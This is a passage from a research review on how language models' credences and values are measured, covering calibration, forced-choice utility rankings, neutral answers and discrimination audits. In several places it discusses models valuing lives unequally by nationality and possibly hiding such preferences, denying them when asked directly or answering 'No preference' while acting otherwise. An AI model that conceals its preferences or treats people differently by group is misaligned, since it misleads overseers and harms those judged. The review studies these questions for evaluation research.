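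Many of the mismatches came from replies that opened with a word such as "Sure" or refused to answer. Normalizing the probabilities over the answer letters hides this. If a model gives "Sure" 96%, "A" 3% and "B" 1%, A's normalized probability is 75%, although the model would start with either letter only 4% of the time. Sample replies in the prompt also strongly affected the first-token choice. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt instead told it to start with a letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers changed less than first-token choices when the prompt changed.

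These models are old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger models, so the rates are probably lower today. Researchers can check by reporting how much probability the letters had before normalization. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar measure for ten open-weight models, in a version that includes models from 2025. On prompts about dice, the permitted answers received at least 98% of the probability on average. On prompts about medical statistics, they received only 75% from Mistral-Small, because the model tended to put the diagnosis in bold and so began with asterisks.

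### The same facts as a question and as a sentence to complete

Mondal and colleagues' main experiment compared answers to multiple-choice questions with the probabilities a model gives when it continues a text. In one case, the prompt stated how common burnout, anxiety and depression were among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards, and that 18% of staff worked in surgical wards. For a staff member called Sam, the figures imply a probability of

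0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%

for burnout and 10.5% for anxiety. Asked for the probability that Sam had anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B gave 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. The researchers then had it complete a sentence about what Sam was "most likely to suffer from". It gave "anxiety" 99.08%, although burnout was more likely.

The first figure concerns the result of a calculation, and the second concerns which diagnosis is most likely. Neither is a 99% credence that Sam has anxiety. The model was wrong about which diagnosis is most likely, but near-certainty was appropriate in a sentence that names the most likely diagnosis. A model that had done the calculation correctly would have been almost certain to write "burnout".

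The dice prompts are a better test, because several continuations are possible and their correct probabilities are known. For one roll of a fair die, Llama gave each face close to one sixth. When the prompt mentioned the result of an earlier roll, Llama's probabilities for the next roll were badly distorted, although the rolls were independent. Across the coin, dice and medical prompts, models often answered the multiple-choice question correctly but gave the highest probability to an unlikely outcome when completing the text.

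### Reading a probability after written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before answering usually determines the answer, and *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that token confidence consistently spikes where the final answer first appears in that reasoning. A token probability measured after the reasoning therefore leaves out the chance that another run would have reached a different answer.

Suppose a model reasons about a question in ten runs. Six argue for "yes" and end by giving it a probability of 99%, while four argue for "no" and end by giving "yes" a probability of 2%. A researcher who reads only one run will record 99% or 2%. The average over all ten is 60.2%, which estimates the probability, before the reasoning is sampled, that the model will answer "yes". Counting the "yes" answers estimates the same probability with slightly more noise, since the standard error is about 15.5 percentage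 points for the count and 15.0 for the average. Averaging needs far fewer runs than counting for the same precision when the reasoning leaves the question open. For example, if every run ended with "yes" at 60%, one run would be enough.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared three readings for a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They asked the model each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and grouped answers with the same meaning. One column of the table shows how often a reading ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. The next shows the root-mean-square calibration error. The last shows how far the sum of the readings for all the different answers to a question was from one.

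| Reading | Correct ranked above wrong | Calibration error | Distance of total from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 55.9% | 0.78 | 5.1 |
| P(True) | 59.6% | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| Agreement between runs | 82.5% | 0.25 | 0 |

Stated confidence and P(True) were close to 100% for almost every answer, including answers that contradicted each other. Agreement between runs varied across the whole range. However, its totals in the last column equal one by construction, so they are not evidence in its favour.

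Another test shows that agreement is not a coherent credence either. Some questions have two parts, and giving the model the answer to the first part should not make it less confident about the whole, but agreement fell in 31% of cases. The other two readings fell less often, but only because they were near 100% with and without that answer. Like any count of sampled answers, agreement measures credence only if the model's output distribution matches its credences. Matta and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates agreement.

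Researchers have also looked for signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning. *PiCSAR* (2025) separates the probability of the reasoning text from the probability of the answer given that text. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) computes the probability of each option after every sentence, which shows when the model settles on one. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), scores based on all the tokens of a mathematical solution had lower calibration errors than scores based on the answer alone, though some confidence intervals overlapped.

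Such scores can measure something other than uncertainty. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested a popular score, the lowest average confidence in any stretch of 2,048 tokens, on 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. For the small model tested, the score mostly reflected the solution's length. Ranking solutions by length predicted correctness at least as well, and once Mallappa accounted for length, the score did not help predict which answers were correct.

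### Comparing stated and token confidence

Early evidence favoured stated confidence for chat models. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five models for either one answer or four candidate answers, with a probability for each. The table gives GPT-4's calibration errors on trivia, school science and questions about common misconceptions.

| Reading | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
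|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four answers | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Considering several answers helped most on the harder questions. Stated confidence was not always better calibrated than sampled answer shares, and on science questions Claude 1's stated confidence in a single answer was worse. Many companies did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from ten samples. Their result therefore compares stated confidence with answer shares, although it is often cited as a comparison with token confidence.

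Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed how much comparisons between token probability and stated confidence depend on the prompt. They collected answers and stated confidence from five open-weight models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. They then kept each answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities after different prompts. One prompt was the bare question followed by "Answer:". Another was the original prompt, which had asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct.

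The average token confidence was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. A researcher who treated these averages as the models' belief in their answers would get an estimate almost five times as high from the original prompt, for the same answers. The calibration error was 0.31 in both cases, but this figure doesn't show that the errors went in opposite directions. Token confidence was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

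Token confidence also ranked a correct answer above a wrong one less often after the bare question (56.8% of the time) than after the original prompt (75.7%). Stated confidence did so 70.2% of the time. In eight of the 20 combinations, whether stated or token confidence had the lower calibration error depended on the prompt.

Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, removed the ranking advantage that stated confidence had over token confidence after the bare question. Chat models presumably tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which lowers the probability of a short answer. Selection also contributed. The models produced these answers because they had high token probabilities after the original prompt, so measuring their probabilities there gives a high figure. Answers that the same models had produced with a different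 prompt scored 19 points lower when measured after the original prompt.

Results were more stable when Kim and Kang listed the options and asked for a letter. Changing the prompt then moved the ranking comparison by only 4.3 points on average and never reversed it. Calibration was also fairly stable for every model except Qwen3.5-9B.

Stated confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate and found that confidence was 11 points higher for the reference form of a correct trivia answer than for an accepted alternative. The models rated correct answers only 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong ones, and gave both the same rating in 46% of pairs. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not include the source of either.

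### Miscalibrated probabilities that still carry information

Token probabilities can rank answers well even if their values are wrong. If a model gives 90% to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one, it is poorly calibrated, but a cutoff at 85% separates the two perfectly. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) gives this example. The study tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found that most were overconfident.

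The 2024 version of Plaut and colleagues' paper tested 14 models. The option letter's probability was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 85.5% of the time for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, and 51.8% of the time for Falcon 7B, the least accurate. Across models, this percentage had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. Calibration error did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so a more accurate model's probabilities were not necessarily closer to how often it was right.

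A total depends on the sizes of the probabilities as well as their ranking, so overconfident probabilities need correcting first. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their chat models on three tests. At that temperature, a 99% probability for one of two options becomes 86%. But choosing a correction requires questions with known answers, which a researcher studying a model's values doesn't have. A correction may also not transfer. Kim and Kang found that one fitted after one prompt did not work after another.

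### Predicting incomes from census data

Most tests of calibration use questions with one correct answer, so a model that knows the subject should be nearly certain. For many questions about people, the available facts do not settle the outcome. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used US census records of 160,000 people. They gave models ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

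One prompt offered two lettered options. The researchers normalized the letters' probabilities and averaged them over both orders of the options. Another prompt asked for the probability as a number. The researchers started the reply with "0." and took the most likely digit at each of the next two positions. In the table, "ranking" is how often a person who earned more than $50,000 got a higher probability than one who earned less.

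| Model | Calibration error, letters | Calibration error, number | Ranking, letters | Ranking, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.08 | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 85% | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.27 | 0.25 | 86% | 84% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 86% | 82% |

Asking for a number improved calibration for most chat models, at a small cost in ranking. Base models had mixed results.

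These calibration errors, which measure the gaps between predicted and actual shares of high earners, also limit the error in the overall estimate. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the mean probability but not in the calibration error, so the mean probability can't differ from the true share by more than the calibration error. For GPT-4o mini, the estimated share of people earning more than $50,000 is therefore within 24 percentage points of the true share when the model answers with letters and within five when it answers with numbers.

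When answering with letters, the base and chat models failed in different ways. Base models gave nearly everyone a probability close to 0.5, while chat models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. As Cruz and colleagues varied the number of facts given to Mixtral 8x7B, the standard deviation of its probabilities stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base version and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the chat version. Argmax exaggerates small differences the most when probabilities are as close to 0.5 as the base version's were. The chat version's probabilities reduce that exaggeration, but only by overstating how much ten facts reveal about a person's income.

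### Round numbers and a habit of high confidence

Models use few of the available numbers when they state their confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative and give its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different values, and it gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies. The researchers saw similar bunching on three other classification tasks and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

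Where the researcher has access to token probabilities, they offer a partial repair. When a model writes "95", it also gives some probability to other digits in both positions. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with

Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 70%, 8 with 20% and 7 with 10%, and the units digit is 5 with 80% and 0 with 20%. The sums are 86 and 4, so the written 95% becomes 90%. The method is approximate, because the probabilities for the units digit assume that the model has already written the 9.

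Across the four tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen's replies before the repair and 1% after it. This made it easier to set aside doubtful answers. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a researcher had to discard 39.7% of the answers when using the written numbers, but only 28.1% when using the repaired ones. The repair recovers differences between answers that rounding had hidden, but the calibration error hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so a mean of the repaired numbers may be as biased as a mean of the written ones.

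Changing the scale helps a little. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers than one from 0 to 100. On a scale from 60 to 100, models still gave numbers near the top, so the numbers seem to reflect a habit as well as an estimate.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this habit a confidence prior. They sampled ten replies per problem from three small reasoning models on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high even when the answer was wrong. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score lowered its calibration error but did not remove the habit, because training can only reinforce confidence levels that the model produces. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1%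 lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A comparison of stated confidence across two topics could understate a real difference in the same way.

### Yes/no priors

A model can also be biased towards the word "yes" or "no", whatever the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They turned off reasoning where possible. They measured bias as a model's accuracy on questions where the correct answer was "yes" minus its accuracy where the correct answer was "no", so a model that always answers "yes" scores +1.

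The scores ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10. Only nine of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both kinds of question.

The bias also depended on wording. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of questions about whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and to 84.5% of the same questions when they were worded with "not correct" or "not valid", although the correct answers were the same. Some of the change may be a reasonable interpretation of the question, since "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. But a researcher who counted the "yes" answers would still see a 61-point difference.

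Hasan and colleagues recorded answers, not token probabilities. But a prior strong enough to change an answer must also change the probabilities, and a weaker prior can change the probabilities without changing any answers.

### How a probability can be worse than a count

Suppose a model has a credence of 2% in each of 900 claims and 93% in each of another 100. Its mean credence is 11.1%. Argmax counts the 100 likely claims as "yes" and the rest as "no", which gives a mean of 10%. If the model states its confidence only in round numbers and avoids 0 and 100, it might write 5% for the unlikely claims and 95% for the likely ones, which gives a mean of 14%.

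The token probabilities might instead contain a prior that doubles the odds of "yes". A credence p then appears as

2p / (1 + p)

which turns 2% into 3.9% and 93% into 96.4%, for a mean of 13.2%. The table compares this set of claims with 1,000 claims at 60%.

| Measure | 900 claims at 2%, 100 at 93% | 1,000 claims at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean credence | 11.1% | 60% |
| Argmax answer share | 10.0% | 100% |
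| Mean of the rounded numbers | 14.0% | 60% |
| Mean token probability with the prior | 13.2% | 75% |

Argmax is the most accurate measure for the first set and by far the least accurate for the second. When a model is nearly certain about each claim, small errors near 0 or 1 can matter more than discretization bias. Rounding does less harm when credences are spread out, because some are rounded up and others down.

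A prior can also distort comparisons between groups, even if it affects both in the same way. Doubling the odds turns credences of 5% and 15% into 9.5% and 26.1%, so a 10-point gap grows to almost 17 points. Doubling the odds also turns 50% and 60% into 66.7% and 75%, so in that case a 10-point gap shrinks to about eight.

A researcher can remove a constant prior by asking about each claim and its opposite. Suppose a model's belief in a claim is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the prior doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The opposite has odds of 2 to 3, which the prior doubles to 4 to 3, or 57%. The two raised probabilities add up to 132% instead of 100%, which reveals the prior. Dividing the claim's doubled odds by the opposite's doubled odds gives 2.25, and the square root of that is the original 1.5. This works only if the prior is equally strong in both questions, and Sonnet's answers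 to "incorrect" and "not correct" show that rewording the opposite can be enough to break that assumption.

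## Forced choices and rankings of model values

Questions about values have no answer key, so studies of what models value mostly ask models to choose between outcomes. The model reads two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and has to name the one it prefers. The researcher repeats this for thousands of pairs and uses the choices to score every outcome. In these forced choices, the model cannot reply that two outcomes are equally good, so even an indifferent model appears to prefer one.

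### How choices become a scale

Repeated choices contain more information than single ones, and researchers usually extract it with a random-utility model. It assumes that the value of each outcome to the chooser varies a little from one reply to the next, and that each reply names the outcome whose value is higher at that moment. The Thurstonian version in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

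P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Software searches for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed choices, and the means give the ranking.

A simpler alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each outcome one score s and sets the odds of choosing x over y at exp(s_x − s_y). Softmax has the same form, so if the model answers with a single token, the difference between the two answers' logits can be used in place of s_x − s_y. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats these logit differences as scaled differences in utility. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses Bradley–Terry scores to rank people, companies and countries by the choices of current models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It converts the scores to Elo points, the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

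Both models measure distance relative to noise. Suppose x is worth 0.1 more than y on some underlying scale. The table shows the size of that gap after fitting for different standard deviations of the difference between the two utilities.

| Noise | Replies that choose x | Gap in standard deviations | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.9% | 0.2 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 1 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 97.7% | 2 | 653 |

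The underlying preference is equally slight in all three rows, so a wide gap in scores, like a wide gap in answer share, is evidence of a consistent preference, not a strong one. If x wins every time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is infinite, and the published number depends on the penalty the researcher adds to keep the scores finite. Post-trained models often give the same answer almost every time, even at temperature 1, so researchers should expect faint preferences to produce some large gaps.

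An indifferent model that picked at random would choose x in about half of its replies, but with few replies per pair, indifference is hard to distinguish from a slight preference. The dashboard collects one reply for each order of the two options, so x can only win 2–0, tie 1–1 or lose 0–2. Random picks would produce these results 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. A model that chose x with 60% probability in either order would produce them 36%, 48% and 16% of the time, and one that always acted on a slight preference for x would produce 2–0 every time.

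### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the options. A single set of utilities predicted choices left out of the fit better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

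Their most striking result concerned human lives. They estimated the utility of outcomes involving different numbers of lives from different countries, and for each country they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. Finding the numbers at which two countries' curves are equal gives an exchange rate. GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, gives the full order of countries, with Nigerians first and Americans last at a rate of about 20 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them outright.

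An exchange rate is better evidence of size than a ranking is. If two countries have the same slope a, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

If all the model's choices become more extreme, a and the difference in b grow by the same factor, so the rate stays the same. Researchers can also find where the choice flips by changing the number of lives, much as Sun and colleagues did by changing the penalties in their tests. A model that used nationality only to break ties would save two Americans rather than one Japanese person, so its rate would be close to 1.

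Still, a weak preference can produce a rate of 10. The rate means that changing the nationality affects the choice as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. If the noise is the same for every outcome, a model that chooses ten Japanese lives over one Japanese life 99% of the time and has a rate of 10 also chooses one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. A model that makes each of these choices only 59% of the time has the same rate. The second model's main fault is that it hardly responds to the number of people saved.

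The question's wording adds some doubt because it describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. A model could read this as a comparison of two pieces of news, without assuming that the people in the other option die. Mazeika and colleagues found similar utilities when they changed the language, phrasing and option labels. But they measured similarity by correlation, and a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even if the smaller gaps between countries change.

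### Always picking "A"

For some pairs of outcomes, a model picks "A" regardless of which outcome is labeled "A". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50/50 split, which the random-utility model treats as equal value.

Their main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000, and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it picked "A" in both orders. So the model responded to the outcomes and defaulted to "A" only when they were close in value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to default to "B". Across many models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders.

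But ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern. Suppose the first position adds 3 to an option's logit, and the model prefers x to y by 0.5. The table shows the probability of choosing x at temperature 1.

| Measure | Probability of x |
|---|---|
| x listed first | 97.1% |
| x listed second | 7.6% |
| Average of the two probabilities | 52.3% |
| Without position bias | 62.2% |

Argmax would give an average of exactly 50% for any preference smaller than 3 and 100% for any larger one. The car example fits this description too. Better predictions after averaging don't show whether the position habit signals indifference, because averaging removes a habit unrelated to the outcomes in either case. The evidence does support the claim that the preference between the two outcomes is small compared with the effect of position.

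A researcher who has the probabilities can avoid most of this loss by averaging log-odds instead. In the example, the log-odds of x are 3.5 in one order and −2.5 in the other, which average to the original 0.5. Fitting a separate term for position works similarly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) adds such a term to a Bradley–Terry model and reports large position biases in several AI models. The AI models in that study also had to carry out the task they chose, so their choices had at least some consequence.

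### Adding "No preference"

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries depended on the lack of a neutral answer. Using the same 11 countries, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it preferred to save one person from one country or one person from another. On a four-point scale, it could strongly or somewhat prefer either option. A five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle. The researchers tested every pair in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1.

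On the four-point scale, the average scores formed a hierarchy of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair, so all countries scored 0.50.

The four-point scale has no answer close to neutral. When the scale is converted to a range from 0 to 1, its two middle answers are 0.33 and 0.67, so even the mildest permitted preference is 0.17 from the midpoint. But always choosing the same number cannot explain the hierarchy, because the effect would cancel out when the order changed. Unless chance produced the differences, GPT-4o's forced answers depended on the country.

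Khan and colleagues conclude that the model values lives equally when it can say so, and that its answers are largely constructed in response to the format. The first conclusion goes beyond what they tested. They compared one life with one life and, as they acknowledge, did not recompute the exchange rates. They found that GPT-4o does not volunteer a preference when the numbers of lives are equal. They did not test whether it would choose one Japanese person over five Americans with a neutral option available, which is the question relevant to the exchange rate.

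### Neutral answers from 24 models

Other models, like GPT-4o, often choose a neutral answer when one is available. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "it depends" when asked which of two values should take priority, such as privacy or truthfulness. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across the models.

The study mainly examined the gap between stated and revealed preferences. To measure stated preferences, the researchers had the models compare 16 values in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action. They ranked the values both ways, leaving out neutral answers, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0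 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

A researcher could therefore report that Llama's stated values barely match its choices, or that they match fairly well, depending on whether the first questionnaire had a neutral option. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 also suggests that neutral answers reflected a lack of firm preference, and that forced answers to the same questions had been mostly noise. If models had used neutral answers to hide firm preferences, leaving out those comparisons should have weakened the link with the forced choices. Some of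 the rise may have come from wording, though, because Mahajan and colleagues also made their questions more uniform than those of the earlier protocol.

Some models answered nearly all of the dilemmas neutrally, which left few choices from which to rank their values, so the near-zero correlations in the last row do not show that models contradict their stated values. A model that took a side in 5% of the dilemmas would have only 150 choices from which to order 16 values. The researchers also counted both "it depends" and "equal preference" as neutral, although a model that answers "it depends" could have a firm view about every specific case and still give no general order.

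### Making an outcome slightly better

If forced choices reflect real utilities, improving an outcome should make a model more likely to choose it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), using 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three better and three worse versions of each outcome, which made seven levels including the original. The versions differed in quality, and the researchers left out categories in which only a quantity could change, so the test does not cover numbers of lives.

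They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question ten times in each order at temperature 0. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gave a curve of seven win rates, which passed if the rate never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves passed on average. Pass rates ranged from 10.1% for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

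Larger models did not consistently score higher. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. Reasoning raised the score of the smallest version, Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%, and also raised the scores of Mini and the full model, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5's chat version from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Badly constructed ladders are unlikely to explain these failures, because when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models' values are less coherent than a good fit to a fixed list of choices suggests.

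The pass mark is very strict, and it favours categorical answers. A single different reply out of 20 can make a curve fail. A curve passes if all seven win rates are the same, so a model that rejects every version of an outcome passes without responding to the improvements. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had notably flat curves. The GLM base model was scored from its token probabilities, so even a tiny dip could count against it. Its curves were still very close to steadily rising ones (an R² of 0.964, where 1 is a perfect fit). Argmax would have hidden many such dips by turning the probabilities before and after the dip into the same answer.

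The test still shows a limit of fitted utilities. They can predict which of two outcomes a model will choose when the outcomes are far apart, yet get the order wrong when they are close together, and a precise exchange rate depends on close comparisons.

### Two readings of a neutral answer

One interpretation is that the model has no preference about nationality, so a forced choice creates an apparent preference and a neutral option reveals the model's indifference. Khan and colleagues lean towards this interpretation, and the stronger correlations in *Mind the Gap* are consistent with it.

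On the other reading, the model learned to give the neutral answer. Developers train assistants to avoid offensive comparisons, and "No preference" is the safe answer to a question about whose life is worth more. The model could still have a preference that affects its advice or decisions, and a forced choice might be the only question that reveals it. Mazeika and colleagues interpret their results this way when they describe the exchange rates as implicit in the model's preferences.

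The dispute is partly about behaviour, so evidence from tasks other than questionnaires matters most. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about countries, religions, animal species and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Other language models judged the texts without being told what was at stake.

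| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better or worse, and the judges could tell the difference, but the outcomes the models had preferred in forced choices did not noticeably improve their work. The 95% interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect remains possible. A preference can also matter without working as an incentive. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

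Other studies give the second reading more support. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence at a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the donation. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, found that models treat matching topics from opposite political sides differently, a bias they call covert. Both results make it unsafe to infer equal treatment from a neutral answer, though neither shows that GPT-4o secretly ranks nationalities. The evidence so far seems to favour indifference or near-indifference for many abstract comparisons, and to leave the question open for topics on which developers have trained models to sound neutral.

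### An experiment to separate them

A first step would be to combine the two designs by offering "No preference" while varying the numbers. Someone who values all lives equally is neutral between saving one American and one Japanese person but should save five Americans over one Japanese person. If GPT-4o did that, an exchange rate of ten to one would not describe its choices when it is free to abstain. If it stayed neutral at five to one or fifty to one, its neutral answers would reflect a rule against comparing nationalities and would not be evidence that it values lives equally.

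That step could not rule out a preference that the model suppresses whenever a prompt contains a comparison. The decisive part would use pairs that the model calls equal when that answer is allowed but ranks consistently when it is not, and would put each member of a pair in a separate conversation. For example, the model could recommend how much of a hospital's emergency fund to spend on a patient, with only the patient's nationality changing between conversations and the diagnosis, cost and chance of survival held fixed. No prompt would contain a comparison, and answering with an amount of money would not force a slight preference into a yes or no.

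| If the neutral answer means | One life against five, neutral option offered | Spending in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Chooses five | Same for every nationality |
| A rule against comparing | Stays neutral | Could go either way |
| A hidden preference | Could go either way | Follows the forced-choice ranking |

A finding of equal spending would be convincing only if the test could detect a real preference. Researchers could check this by training one copy of a model to favour a nationality while claiming neutrality, training another to treat all nationalities alike, and seeing whether the spending task distinguishes them. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses an easier check, in which the prompt supplies the correct answer. Its prompts describe a user who has a preference on one matter and is indifferent on another, and the model answers for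 that user from menus with and without an indifferent option. This can show whether a model correctly reports indifference stated in the prompt, though the preferences are the user's rather than the model's.

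## Ties, ratings and rankings in discrimination audits

Discrimination audits ask language models to judge people, using a design from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In the AI version, a model takes the employer's place. The applications are identical apart from a name or another sign of group membership, so a consistent difference in treatment should be due to that sign.

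In a discrimination audit, the model may rate each application, answer yes or no, choose between two applications or rank several. Audits have found different results on whether models favour or penalize women and minorities, sometimes for the same model, and these differences in format may be one reason.

### One half-point lead, six results

Suppose a model scores applications from 0 to 100 and adds half a point when the applicant's name is from one group. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 70 for the favoured group, a mean of 69.5 for the other, and a standard deviation of 10 for both. The table shows what an audit would record if the model always acted on its scores.

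| Format | Favoured group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Yes/no, with a cutoff at 70 | 50.0% yes | 48.0% yes |
| Choice between two different applications | 51.4% chosen | 48.6% chosen |
| Choice between identical applications | 100% chosen | 0% chosen |
| The same choice, with a tie for gaps under one point | All ties | All ties |
| The same choice without ties, if first place adds three points | 50% chosen | 50% chosen |

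The name changes a yes/no answer only for applications within half a point of the cutoff. In a choice between two different applications, their merits usually outweigh the name. When the applications are identical, the name decides every time because nothing else differs. This is an extreme case of the amplification near a threshold described earlier. In the last row, the audit balances the order of the applications, and the bonus for first place hides the lean, as in the earlier examples of position bias.

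If a model has to choose between otherwise identical files, its choice can reflect only their position, their labels, a preference for one name, or chance.

Audits often report a selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the other's. Under US guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The yes/no row gives a ratio of 0.96. In a choice between two candidates, the two rates add up to 100%, so a split of 44 to 56 is enough to bring the ratio below 0.8.

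In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six formats on the same 210 résumés, which covered 14 jobs. They made stronger and weaker versions of each basic résumé by adding or removing qualifications. For a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. The score fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones, but the model shortlisted every version every time. Across all the jobs, a cutoff score of 53 best matched its yes/no answers, and all three scores are above that.

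The scores also showed that a model weighed some required qualifications more heavily than others in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, but the yes/no answers showed this in only 15.

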